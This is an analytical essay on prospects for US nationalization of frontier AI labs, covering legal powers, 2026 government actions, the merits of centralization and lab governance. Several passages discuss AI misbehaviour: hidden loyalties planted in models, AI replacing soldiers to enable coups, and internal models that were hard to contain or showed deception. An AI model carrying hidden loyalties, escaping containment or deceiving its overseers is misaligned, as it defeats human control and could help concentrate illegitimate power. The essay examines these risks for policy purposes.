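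1. Regulation sets conditions for developing, releasing or selling a model and leaves other decisions to the company. An agency needs a statute behind every rule. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, for example, the Commerce Department can demand a license before a company sends certain technologies abroad or shares them with a foreign national inside the United States.
2. Contracts let the government pay for models or research and attach its own conditions. A company can refuse, and Congress must have provided the money.
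3. Security mandates prescribe who may work on a model and where, with background checks, guarded buildings and monitoring. The government can demand these of any company that handles classified information, but it has much less power over one that doesn't. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapon designs secret from the moment anyone creates them, and AI has no equivalent.
4. Equity stakes make the government a part-owner. A company can issue or donate shares by agreement, while a purchase needs money that Congress has approved for such a use.
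5. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to compel companies to accept defense orders and to put those orders first.
6. Expropriation transfers the company, or assets such as its weights, to the state.

This ranks the instruments by legal severity, but a more severe instrument does not always give the government more control. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, with no board seat and a promise to vote with the directors in most cases. An export order can give officials far more influence over a company than that, even if the government owns no shares in it.

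The fifth instrument comes closest to creating The Project without a new law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains how this might work. The president can compel companies to accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense", and can control the distribution of the materials, services and facilities the effort needs. If the government claimed enough chips and data centers for its own program, nobody else could train a frontier model. Shareholders would still own the labs, but the effect could be much the same as nationalization.

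The paper presents this only as a possibility, and caution is warranted because the Commerce Department's rules under the Defense Production Act let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. A lab could argue that this exemption covers a model built to military specifications. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth nevertheless threatened to use the act against Anthropic during a contract dispute early in 2026, according to an article in The Atlantic that Claw Times summarizes. The article, based on a dozen conversations with former officials, policy experts and legal scholars, described possible outcomes ranging from utility-style regulation to full nationalization.

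Expropriating the labs would almost certainly require an act of Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but Truman did not use that power, and Congress let it lapse in 1953. If Congress authorized expropriation, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners just compensation, probably hundreds of billions of dollars for the leading labs.

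Rules can also be so strict that they amount to taking property. *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, an unsigned online analysis, describes the test courts use, from the Supreme Court's 1978 *Penn Central* decision. Judges consider the economic damage to the owner, how far the rule upsets the expectations on which people invested, and the character of the government's action. A permanent ban on private frontier training might well count as a taking that requires compensation, whereas delaying a product by a few weeks probably would not. The same analysis points out that researchers could leave a nationalized lab. The state would then own the weights but lose the people who know how to build the next model, which would matter less if AI already did most of the research.

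Given these obstacles, a government might prefer to stop short of ownership. *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 paper from the research group Convergence Analysis, predicts that as security worries grow, officials will use one policy lever after another until the line between regulation and nationalization blurs. According to the paper, officials can meet their security needs in nearly every scenario by combining levers, and they will take full ownership only as a last resort. The paper calls a new Manhattan Project unrealistic, partly because private investors had already put more than $1 trillion into the industry. In reply to a reader, a co-author added that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control.

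The concept also has critics who oppose government control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* uses "soft" nationalization more narrowly, to mean equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, and rejects both this and the hard kind. The institute argues that both assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets, and that the history of state control over communications technology is a reason not to try it again. A different problem with Convergence Analysis's forecast is that it is nearly as hard to prove wrong as Aschenbrenner's if every new rule counts as a step toward nationalization.

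### National programs on paper

In November 2024, five months after the essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the first official call for something like The Project. The commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a program, says that Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years and that Aschenbrenner's essays brought it into the mainstream.

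The commission's specific proposals were less dramatic. It asked for long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and for the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. These are the second and fifth instruments on the list. It did not ask for a state laboratory or a merger, and its recommendations are not binding because it is an advisory body.

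President Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he launched it by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train models on them for research, and build AI agents that test hypotheses. The department soon announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The program includes the leading labs, but its purpose is to speed up science. It gives officials no say over what the labs train for themselves, and an executive order cannot appropriate money.

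A third initiative sounds closer to Aschenbrenner's idea. On October 4, 2026, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force". Its leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump said it would coordinate the government's efforts to lead in AI but did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, adds that the task force will consult consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Such wide consultation makes it look more like a coordinating committee than a wartime command. Still,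 choosing an intelligence chief to lead it fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that AI would become mainly a matter of national security.

### The offer of equity

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the federal government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) links the remark to a proposed Public Wealth Fund, to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic stayed out of the scheme. Trump was still exploring the idea on June 22, according to Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026). In early July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI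 companies to give the US government* (2026).

The discussion was about money. Trump argued that a stake would make the American people rich, but a shareholder with 5% usually cannot tell a company what to build. A stake of that size could even work against control, because a government that profits from a lab's growth has a reason not to slow it down. The proposal is therefore little evidence of whether The Project is coming, even though headlines about it used the language of nationalization.

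### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, a week after Trump's remarks, his Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models. It told Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

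Officials had therefore demanded less than a full shutdown, but Anthropic saw no other way to comply. The parties disagree about why the order was issued. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities in Fable 5, which he said had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after the company had agreed to additional safeguards and after a review that Miller (2026) describes in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

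Lawyers immediately recognized the order as a new kind of control. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation and advised AI developers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

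Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. That is a fair point about keeping a capability from foreigners, but the order worked as a means of controlling a company. The government used one letter to take a leading lab's best products off the market for 18 days and got additional safeguards in return, without a new statute or an equity stake. An export rule shuts off a lab's products for everyone when the lab has foreign customers and staff and no way to separate them from the Americans.

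### The NSA and code-breaking research

By the time of that dispute or soon after, the government was also in private talks with the labs about mathematics. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on problems that could help to break encryption. The labs had not done so but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes for the US government, asked the labs to pause.

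VandeHei was unsure whether all the companies had complied. A Reuters report from the same day, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said they had. Its two unnamed sources said Google had nearly stopped its research in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Citing the New York Times, Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the NSA also wanted the labs to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency.

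According to Reuters' sources, the agency is also considering proposals to require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the NSA a first look at significant findings, and limit what commercial users can do with AI in this field. It isn't known whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government usually asks for clearances from people who work on its own secret projects and has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. In the 1990s it tried and failed to control the export and use of strong encryption programs.

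OpenAI and Anthropic responded publicly on December 5 with a joint statement saying that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat, and the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. They had restricted their models' ability to find further weaknesses, but warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They did not announce a pause. In a podcast the next day, Altman went further toward the government's position, calling code-breaking a special case in which the government has rightly decided that it makes the decisions.

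Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the NSA's approach will fail because foreign companies can do the same research freely and nobody can monopolize a mathematical discovery. 杨 (2026), in *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制*, reports his view and also reports that American labs employ many foreign experts, some of whom might lose access to their own results if those became secret.

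The cryptography pause is the closest thing so far to the "voluntary" cooperation that Aschenbrenner predicted. Three rivals stopped part of their research at the request of an intelligence agency. Such a request needs no statute and leaves courts nothing to review. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. His claim is hard to check because he doesn't identify the models or the legal authority officials used, but it is consistent with the June order and the pause.

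### Calls for public ownership

Nobody in the government has proposed outright seizure, but some people outside it have. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for it from the left. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at risk. Aschenbrenner makes the same comparison and also doesn't trust chief executives with such power. But he wants a government project so that the United States can win a race with China, while Ackerman wants to take power from the owners. A joint venture that left the labs' shareholders in place might satisfy Aschenbrenner but would give Ackerman very little of what he wants.

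Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes that if investors decide the labs have no financial value, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. This is the cheapest route to public ownership, because just compensation for a failing company is small. However, it depends on a market crash, whereas Aschenbrenner expects the industry to grow until the government has to get involved.

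### How much of the Project exists

| Part of The Project | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The government directs frontier research | It has restricted models and persuaded labs to pause cryptography research; no public evidence that it chooses what they train |
| The leading labs merge | They remain separate, competing companies |
| Congress appropriates trillions of dollars | It has not; companies and their investors pay for the clusters |
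| Senate-confirmed officials are in charge | Clayton holds a Senate-confirmed post, but his task force has no announced powers |
| Core researchers move to a secure site | No sign of this; the NSA has asked for a small dedicated team in cryptography alone |
| Companies pursue civilian uses after the danger has passed | They already sell their models to the public |

By the stricter test, The Project does not exist. The government does not decide what the labs train, but it now has something close to a veto over what they release and, in one field, over what they study. This is much more control than it had in June 2024, when Aschenbrenner's critics could reasonably doubt that it would interfere at all. There is also still time for his forecast to come true, since he allowed until 2028.

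So far Convergence Analysis has described the process more accurately than Aschenbrenner. Officials have used the most readily available tool each time, first an export rule and then a private request, and have avoided the burdens of ownership. They can probably continue this way as long as they mainly want the labs to stop or delay something. But building a trillion-dollar cluster with public money or forcing rival companies into one organization would almost certainly require Congress to act. A secret project could begin with contracts and classified work, but one on the scale Aschenbrenner predicted would be difficult to hide.

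## Would one national project be faster or safer than competing companies?

Aschenbrenner wants a national project to reach superintelligence before China does, and to be able to stop on the way if the work turns dangerous. Stopping would delay the project, so his plan in Situational Awareness is to bring the best Western scientists together, use "every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips used to train AI models), and build a lead large enough that the project can use part of it for safety.

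He doesn't think competing companies can do the same. They are startups with commercial incentives, and at least some would neglect safety to get through the intelligence explosion first. He imagines a week in which the measurements of a new model are ambiguous, someone has to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, and spies report that China has stolen the weights. Regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but a bureaucracy that spends years on evaluations and standards would be little help then. He compares the task to fighting a war, which requires a single chain of command.

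He is much less sure that the government would do it well, and argues only that leaving superintelligence to startups is closer to "praying for the best". He calls the project's competence perhaps the most important open question. In 2024 he complained that hardly anyone had worked on it, though several people have since.

### What a merger would add

If the government merged three labs with equal numbers of chips, the merged lab would have three times the computing power of each, a gain of about 0.48 of an order of magnitude (OOM). That is a head start of nearly six months at the series' pace of 1 OOM a year, but only about five weeks in an intelligence explosion of 5 OOMs a year. The gain comes only once, because after the merger the lab can grow no faster than the supply of chips and electricity.

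The true figure could be higher. A merged lab would have all the methods that each lab now keeps from the others. It could also run three times as many experiments, and computing power for experiments would probably be the main limit on automated researchers.

Other effects would slow the merged lab down. Many of the chips it would use now serve paying customers, whose fees help finance the next cluster. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also lists bureaucracy, the loss of competing ideas and possible Chinese disruption, such as a blockade of Taiwan. Forethought could not tell whether the extra computing power would outweigh these effects.

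Security would take time too. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. It concludes that a national project would need a new data center, since the teams studying whether to upgrade existing ones doubted that it was possible. Intelligence specialists also warned against spreading the project over several sites, because a spy could attack the links between them. If the report is right, the government could not pool chips just by connecting the labs' existing clusters, and would first have to spend a long time building.

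Public money would add less than once seemed likely. At their peak, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of US GDP, which would be about $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis points out that investors had committed roughly that much each year to Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. The Harrises already doubted in 2025 that the government could pay for a whole project, when the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. They suggest giving investors a return from any models that the project can safely sell. This would help with funding but bring back the commercial incentive that Aschenbrenner wants to remove. Congress would also have to provide money that doesn't expire at the end of the fiscal year, or each budget standoff could freeze the work.

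### The Manhattan Project as a model

In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The comparison is now common in Washington. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

The Manhattan Project is a mixed precedent for speed. The government that built the bomb first let most of 1939 to 1941 go by. Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, believed this slowness set the work back by at least a year. Once the full-scale effort began in December 1941, it took 43 months to test a weapon. An AI project that started in January 2027 and took as long would finish in August 2030, by which time Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to exist. The AI project would start with far more than the Manhattan Project did, since the labs, chips and researchers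 already exist, but merging the labs would interrupt their work.

The goals are different too. The Manhattan Project had to produce one kind of weapon for one customer, and a test showed within seconds whether it worked. No comparable test can show that a superintelligence will do what its owners want. The government had to lead in the 1940s because no company had reason to build an atomic bomb, but companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

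Gibbons argues that AI would cause harm differently from nuclear weapons. A president who launches nuclear weapons could kill millions of people within half an hour. The head of an AI company who releases a dangerous model harms nobody directly, but people all over the world can then use it to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Nothing in the nuclear field resembles the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. This partly helps Aschenbrenner's case, because a state project without customers would have less reason to release such a model. Gibbons does accept the analogy's point about the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. However, an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, so handing AI to the government would not by itself remove that danger.

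### Innovation under state control

The R Street Institute, which opposes any government ownership of AI, says markets discover what works by letting many firms try different ideas, most of which turn out to be wrong. If the state owned the labs, officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and companies would focus on pleasing them. The institute cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American air fares and routes. President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to reform the board in the late 1970s, but Kahn concluded that it was so devoted to protecting the airlines that it should be abolished. More recently, the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois. Members of Congress would surely take a similar interest in where a national AI project put its data centers.

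These cases come from ordinary industries in peacetime, so they are weak evidence about a crash program with a single aim. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of producing bomb fuel at the same time, and when one bomb design failed in 1944, it moved its scientists to another. A single organization can therefore test rival ideas if its leaders want it to. But when the leaders are wrong, a scientist who disagrees can't join or start a competitor. A group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. If the government had merged the American labs a year earlier, they would have had to persuade their superiors instead.

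Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists whom the Harrises interviewed, including some who worked for the government, did not think the government could run such a project well from day to day. Frontier AI changes too quickly and requires fast, confident bets of money and talent. The Harrises consider the Department of Energy the most likely owner because it has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear secrets, but they would limit its role to general supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI and the chain of command. The labs would supply the technical expertise in a public-private partnership. This is close to the joint venture that Aschenbrenner expects, so the two sides disagree more about whether to merge the labs than about who would do the research.

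A secure project would move researchers from San Francisco to a remote site and keep them under surveillance. Some would refuse, but the Harrises suspect that many of the best would come because they see superintelligence as a calling and would hate to miss it. Vetting is a bigger obstacle than recruitment, because a large share of researchers at the American labs are Chinese nationals and official security clearances take too long to be practical.

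A merger seems more likely to slow American AI down than to speed it up, at least for the first year or two. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the gain in computing power would be modest, while the construction, vetting and reorganization would all come at the start. A delay would be bad for a country in a close race, but a slower project might be safer.

### Racing and the power to delay

A single project would remove competition between American labs, which Forethought accepts is probably a benefit. The benefit may be smaller than it appears, because teams within one project can also compete with each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also improves safety in some ways. Companies examine their rivals' models for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to make their products safer if customers can tell the difference.

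Another argument for centralization comes from simple probability. If *n* labs each have an independent chance *p* of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If four labs each have an independent 5% chance of a dangerous failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 19%. One project would then be safer than the four labs as long as its own risk stayed below 19%, even if it were much more careless than any of them. This advantage shrinks if the labs use similar methods, because they would tend to fail together. If they always failed together, four labs would be no riskier than one. Foreign labs also add to the risk whatever the United States does.

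The effect on competition with China is harder to judge. According to Forethought, a merger that sped up American AI could actually reduce the pressure to race, because a country with a longer lead has more room to go slowly later, which is Aschenbrenner's idea of spending the lead. But China might respond by speeding up, and American leaders who had justified the project to Congress as a race would find it politically difficult to stop.

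The timing is also awkward for his plan. In an intelligence explosion of 5 OOMs a year, a three-month delay would set the United States back 1.25 OOMs, or a factor of about 18 in effective compute, against a rival that kept moving at the same pace. Merging three equal labs would make up for only about five weeks of the delay. The United States would need to start two months ahead of China to come out level, and further ahead to keep any lead. If its lead is that long, several labs under a common rule could delay by the same amount without merging.

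The Manhattan Project gives reason to doubt that a single national project would show restraint. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that several of the project's scientists later blamed its lack of caution on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. Its leaders accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, a single body had the authority to wait but went ahead with the test in July, though the war with Japan was still going on.

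Forethought is also unsure whether a single project would reduce theft. It would have fewer systems to protect and more money for protecting them, but it would be a more attractive target for spies. The government could also provide strong security to several companies instead. Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no American competitors with the knowledge to expose misconduct and less reason to sell its best models, which would leave everyone else weaker.

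Forethought tentatively concludes that centralization is "probably net bad" and warns against confidence in either direction. The verdict depends partly on how likely an AI catastrophe seems. Forethought's researchers put the risk of doom from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those of its makers) below 10%. The Harrises spoke to 12 current or former researchers at the leading labs, whose typical estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence ranged from 10% to 80%. The two risks are not quite the same, but someone who believes the higher figures should care more about stopping a reckless lab and may accept more concentrated power to do so. Forethought makes the same point in its list of ways it could be wrong.

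### How to build a safer project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI, but she starts with three priorities for making a centralized project less dangerous. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as intended. It should keep open the option of giving up the race if nobody can build such an AI safely. Its leaders should also plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI, including how to use an advantage without resorting to violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty.

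She then proposes seven features:

| Feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. Urgent warnings go straight to the president and the project's leaders. Staff can dissent anonymously and have a panel resolve the dispute. |
| Pause protocols | Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run. A longer halt needs approval from more and more senior people. The president can also order a halt. |
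| Board oversight | A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves large training runs and the use of new models for research. |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors check that the safety methods work. A separate team estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each stage. |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts outside the AI teams track rivals' progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights, threats of war or a coup within the project. |
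| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement on AI. |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how much authority AI systems receive and how far they may speed up research. Safety research gets its own agenda for using them. |

The pause rules depend on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would be expected less than once in 10,000 years. An AI team would have to present a safety case before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model within the project, and before giving it access to more systems or data. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved, and it would stop if the team could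 not make the case.

Separating the analysts from the AI teams is a response to the mistakes of the 1940s. A team that wants to move faster has an incentive to exaggerate its rivals' progress, and the geopolitics division would not have that incentive.

Hastings-Woodhouse identifies one clear advantage of a single project. It could adopt one set of thresholds for pausing without worrying about American competitors. Companies do worry about them, and Anthropic's 2024 safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. But nearly all the features in the table would also work for separate companies. Congress could require reports, audits and safety cases from three labs as easily as from one, and could give one board the power to halt any of them.

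Forethought suggests something similar, with several projects that need a central body's approval before they train a significantly more capable model. It also proposes limiting the leading lab's advantage by making it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At the series' usual pace, this would limit its lead to about a year, and in an intelligence explosion to less than two and a half months. The limit would therefore tighten as a lead became more dangerous. However, the rule would also put powerful weights in more places where spies could steal them.

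Aschenbrenner could reply that a board is just another regulator and too slow for a crisis. That is fair for rules that take years to write, but a board with technical staff inside the labs could decide on one training run at a time. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that officials can act quickly when they have the legal power, though stopping a training run would require different powers and much more technical knowledge.

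Hastings-Woodhouse says her rules would delay AGI, because nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a model far more advanced than today's, but she thinks a project should accept the delay. Her limit on automated research would be especially hard to combine with Aschenbrenner's plan. If AI sped up research 30 times, people might need 30 times as many hours to review the work, and even his tenfold speedup would require ten times as many. A government that had started the project to beat China would be under great pressure to relax this limit first.

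The Harrises expect that pressure too. Many of the lab employees they interviewed thought that if a model showed signs of deceiving people, their managers would apply a superficial fix and carry on. A government race could create the same temptation. The Harrises therefore want separate leaders for strategy, security and control to jointly approve major training runs. A full-time technical official would watch for loss of control and report directly to the head of the project, and the overseers would talk to researchers without going through their managers. The project would also need the power to halt after a serious breach or if evidence suggested that nobody could control the system.

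The Harrises are just as worried about timing. Congress would probably provide enough money only after AI had done something obviously comparable to a weapon of mass destruction, and by then it might be too late to build secure facilities. Everyone they asked agreed that the project would use too much energy to be kept secret, so foreign rivals would know about it from the start. Aschenbrenner proposes starting the project early. The Harrises recommend securing the supply chains, data centers and labs now, whether or not a national project follows. This is the better advice for a government unsure about the forecast, because the work would be useful in either case.

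### Have companies held back without being forced to?

Aschenbrenner's argument from racing implies that a company will not give up an advantage for safety while its competitors keep going. In September 2026 OpenAI gave one up, at least for a while. It scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

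OpenAI had close competitors and customers waiting, so this is evidence against the strongest version of the argument. But it is only one case, and the sacrifice was limited because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company may also have had other motives, such as fear of lawsuits or government action.

OpenAI also kept developing new models. Earlier in September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Executives who could slow their own companies but ask the whole industry to slow down probably believe that doing it alone would hurt those companies too much. Aschenbrenner described this problem, but a common rule would address it just as well as a merger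 would.

Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. According to Faisal (2026), who summarizes the Axios article in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, some of the models have been difficult or even impossible to contain during internal tests. Staff are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training more powerful models altogether. Neither company has announced such a plan. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

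Anthropic is right about that, and it limits what we can conclude from the 2026 cases. Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it does not prevent spies from stealing the weights or the model from escaping control inside the lab. An intelligence explosion would also take place inside a lab, among models that work on their successors and that no customer has used, so a company could withhold them all and still race as hard as before.

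The companies have therefore shown some restraint in what they sell, but none has shown that it would stop training while a competitor continued. That is the strongest remaining argument for an outside authority, which would need to see the internal models, talk to their testers and be able to halt every lab at once. It would not need to own the labs, and if it ran them, it would be judging its own work.

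## Chain of command, secrecy and civil liberties

Aschenbrenner also argues for state control on grounds that would hold even if private labs were faster and more careful. Democracies have decided that elected governments control the armed forces. He expects superintelligence to be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon anyone has, so he concludes that no chief executive should command it. In Situational Awareness he asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He considers The Project the conservative choice because the alternative is a radical bet that AI executives with military power would become benevolent dictators.

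Aschenbrenner thinks that if private labs develop superintelligence, a chief executive could plausibly overthrow the US government. A footnote adds that the coup would not need the lab's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. He also worries that an employee could misuse a model without anyone noticing, because the labs don't vet their staff and have few internal controls.

### Why he calls the argument Burkean

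In 1790 the British politician Edmund Burke attacked the French Revolution for replacing old institutions with designs drawn from theory. He believed that long-lasting institutions carry practical lessons nobody could have worked out in advance. Aschenbrenner applies this to AI, arguing that the American constitution, courts, laws and habits, such as generals refusing illegal orders, have restrained the government for more than two centuries. In his view, these institutions keep the US military from killing nearly every civilian in the country or seizing power, which it could already do, and nobody thinks the country would be safer if private companies had their own nuclear weapons. By contrast, he writes, the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested."

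This is a persuasive case against leaving everything to the labs. It is less clear that Burke would have approved of The Project, which would be a new institution, set up in a hurry and partly in secret, with more power than any American agency has ever had. A long record also counts only while the conditions that produced it last. For two centuries the government has had to act through very large numbers of people, and The Project would build machines that can do those people's jobs.

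### OpenAI's board and Anthropic's founders

Aschenbrenner doesn't name the lab whose governance collapsed, but he almost certainly means OpenAI. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled the company, and its duty was to the mission that AGI should benefit humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and had no seat on the board. On November 17 the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with them. By the following Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of those employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

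The directors had the legal power to remove their chief executive but could not make his removal last, which supports Aschenbrenner. However, employees defeated them by threatening to leave. They did so to support the chief executive, and could have made the same threat against him. This is also a single episode in which the directors barely explained themselves, so it is weak grounds for predicting how a board with clear evidence of danger would fare.

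Anthropic has tried a sturdier design. According to Fortune's account of its October 2026 IPO filing, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share, held through a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders keep that vote even if they give away most of their equity, and lose it only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

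The trust protects the company from its shareholders. However, Microsoft prevailed in 2023 because it could hire OpenAI's staff, not because it had the votes, and no share structure prevents that. The design also concentrates power in seven people whom no voter chose, which is unlikely to reassure anyone who objects to private command, and an amendment can change the trust's power. No crisis has yet tested the arrangement. Aschenbrenner is right that lab governance is a weak basis for controlling a weapon. His case for state control then depends on whether the state's own checks on power would survive the technology.

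### An army that cannot refuse

A constitution restrains a ruler only if people act on it. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers carried out their orders slowly and reluctantly, and within hours legislators entered the building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the reluctance of soldiers and police officers had helped make that vote possible.

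*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators today rely on soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the government. Advanced AI could do both jobs, so a ruler might no longer need these people. Davidson and his coauthors consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects most likely to attempt an AI-assisted coup, and they think one could succeed in an established democracy.

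The 2025 paper "AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone who trains a model could give it a hidden loyalty that later users, including the military, fail to detect. Or a few people could keep sole access to the models that are best at hacking, strategy and weapons design. A government project might make hidden loyalties harder to plant, because it could vet staff and audit the models. But it would also put the best models in one place, where a few officials could restrict access on security grounds. A head of state is also better placed than anyone else to demand systems that put his orders first.

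A simple calculation shows why replacing people matters so much. If an illegal order needs *n* people, and each has an independent chance *q* of refusing or exposing it, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 500 people each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of refusing an order and decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.7%. With 500 copies of one model that always decide alike, it rises to 99%. The 0.7% figure is only an illustration, because real soldiers influence each other and commanders can work around one refusal.

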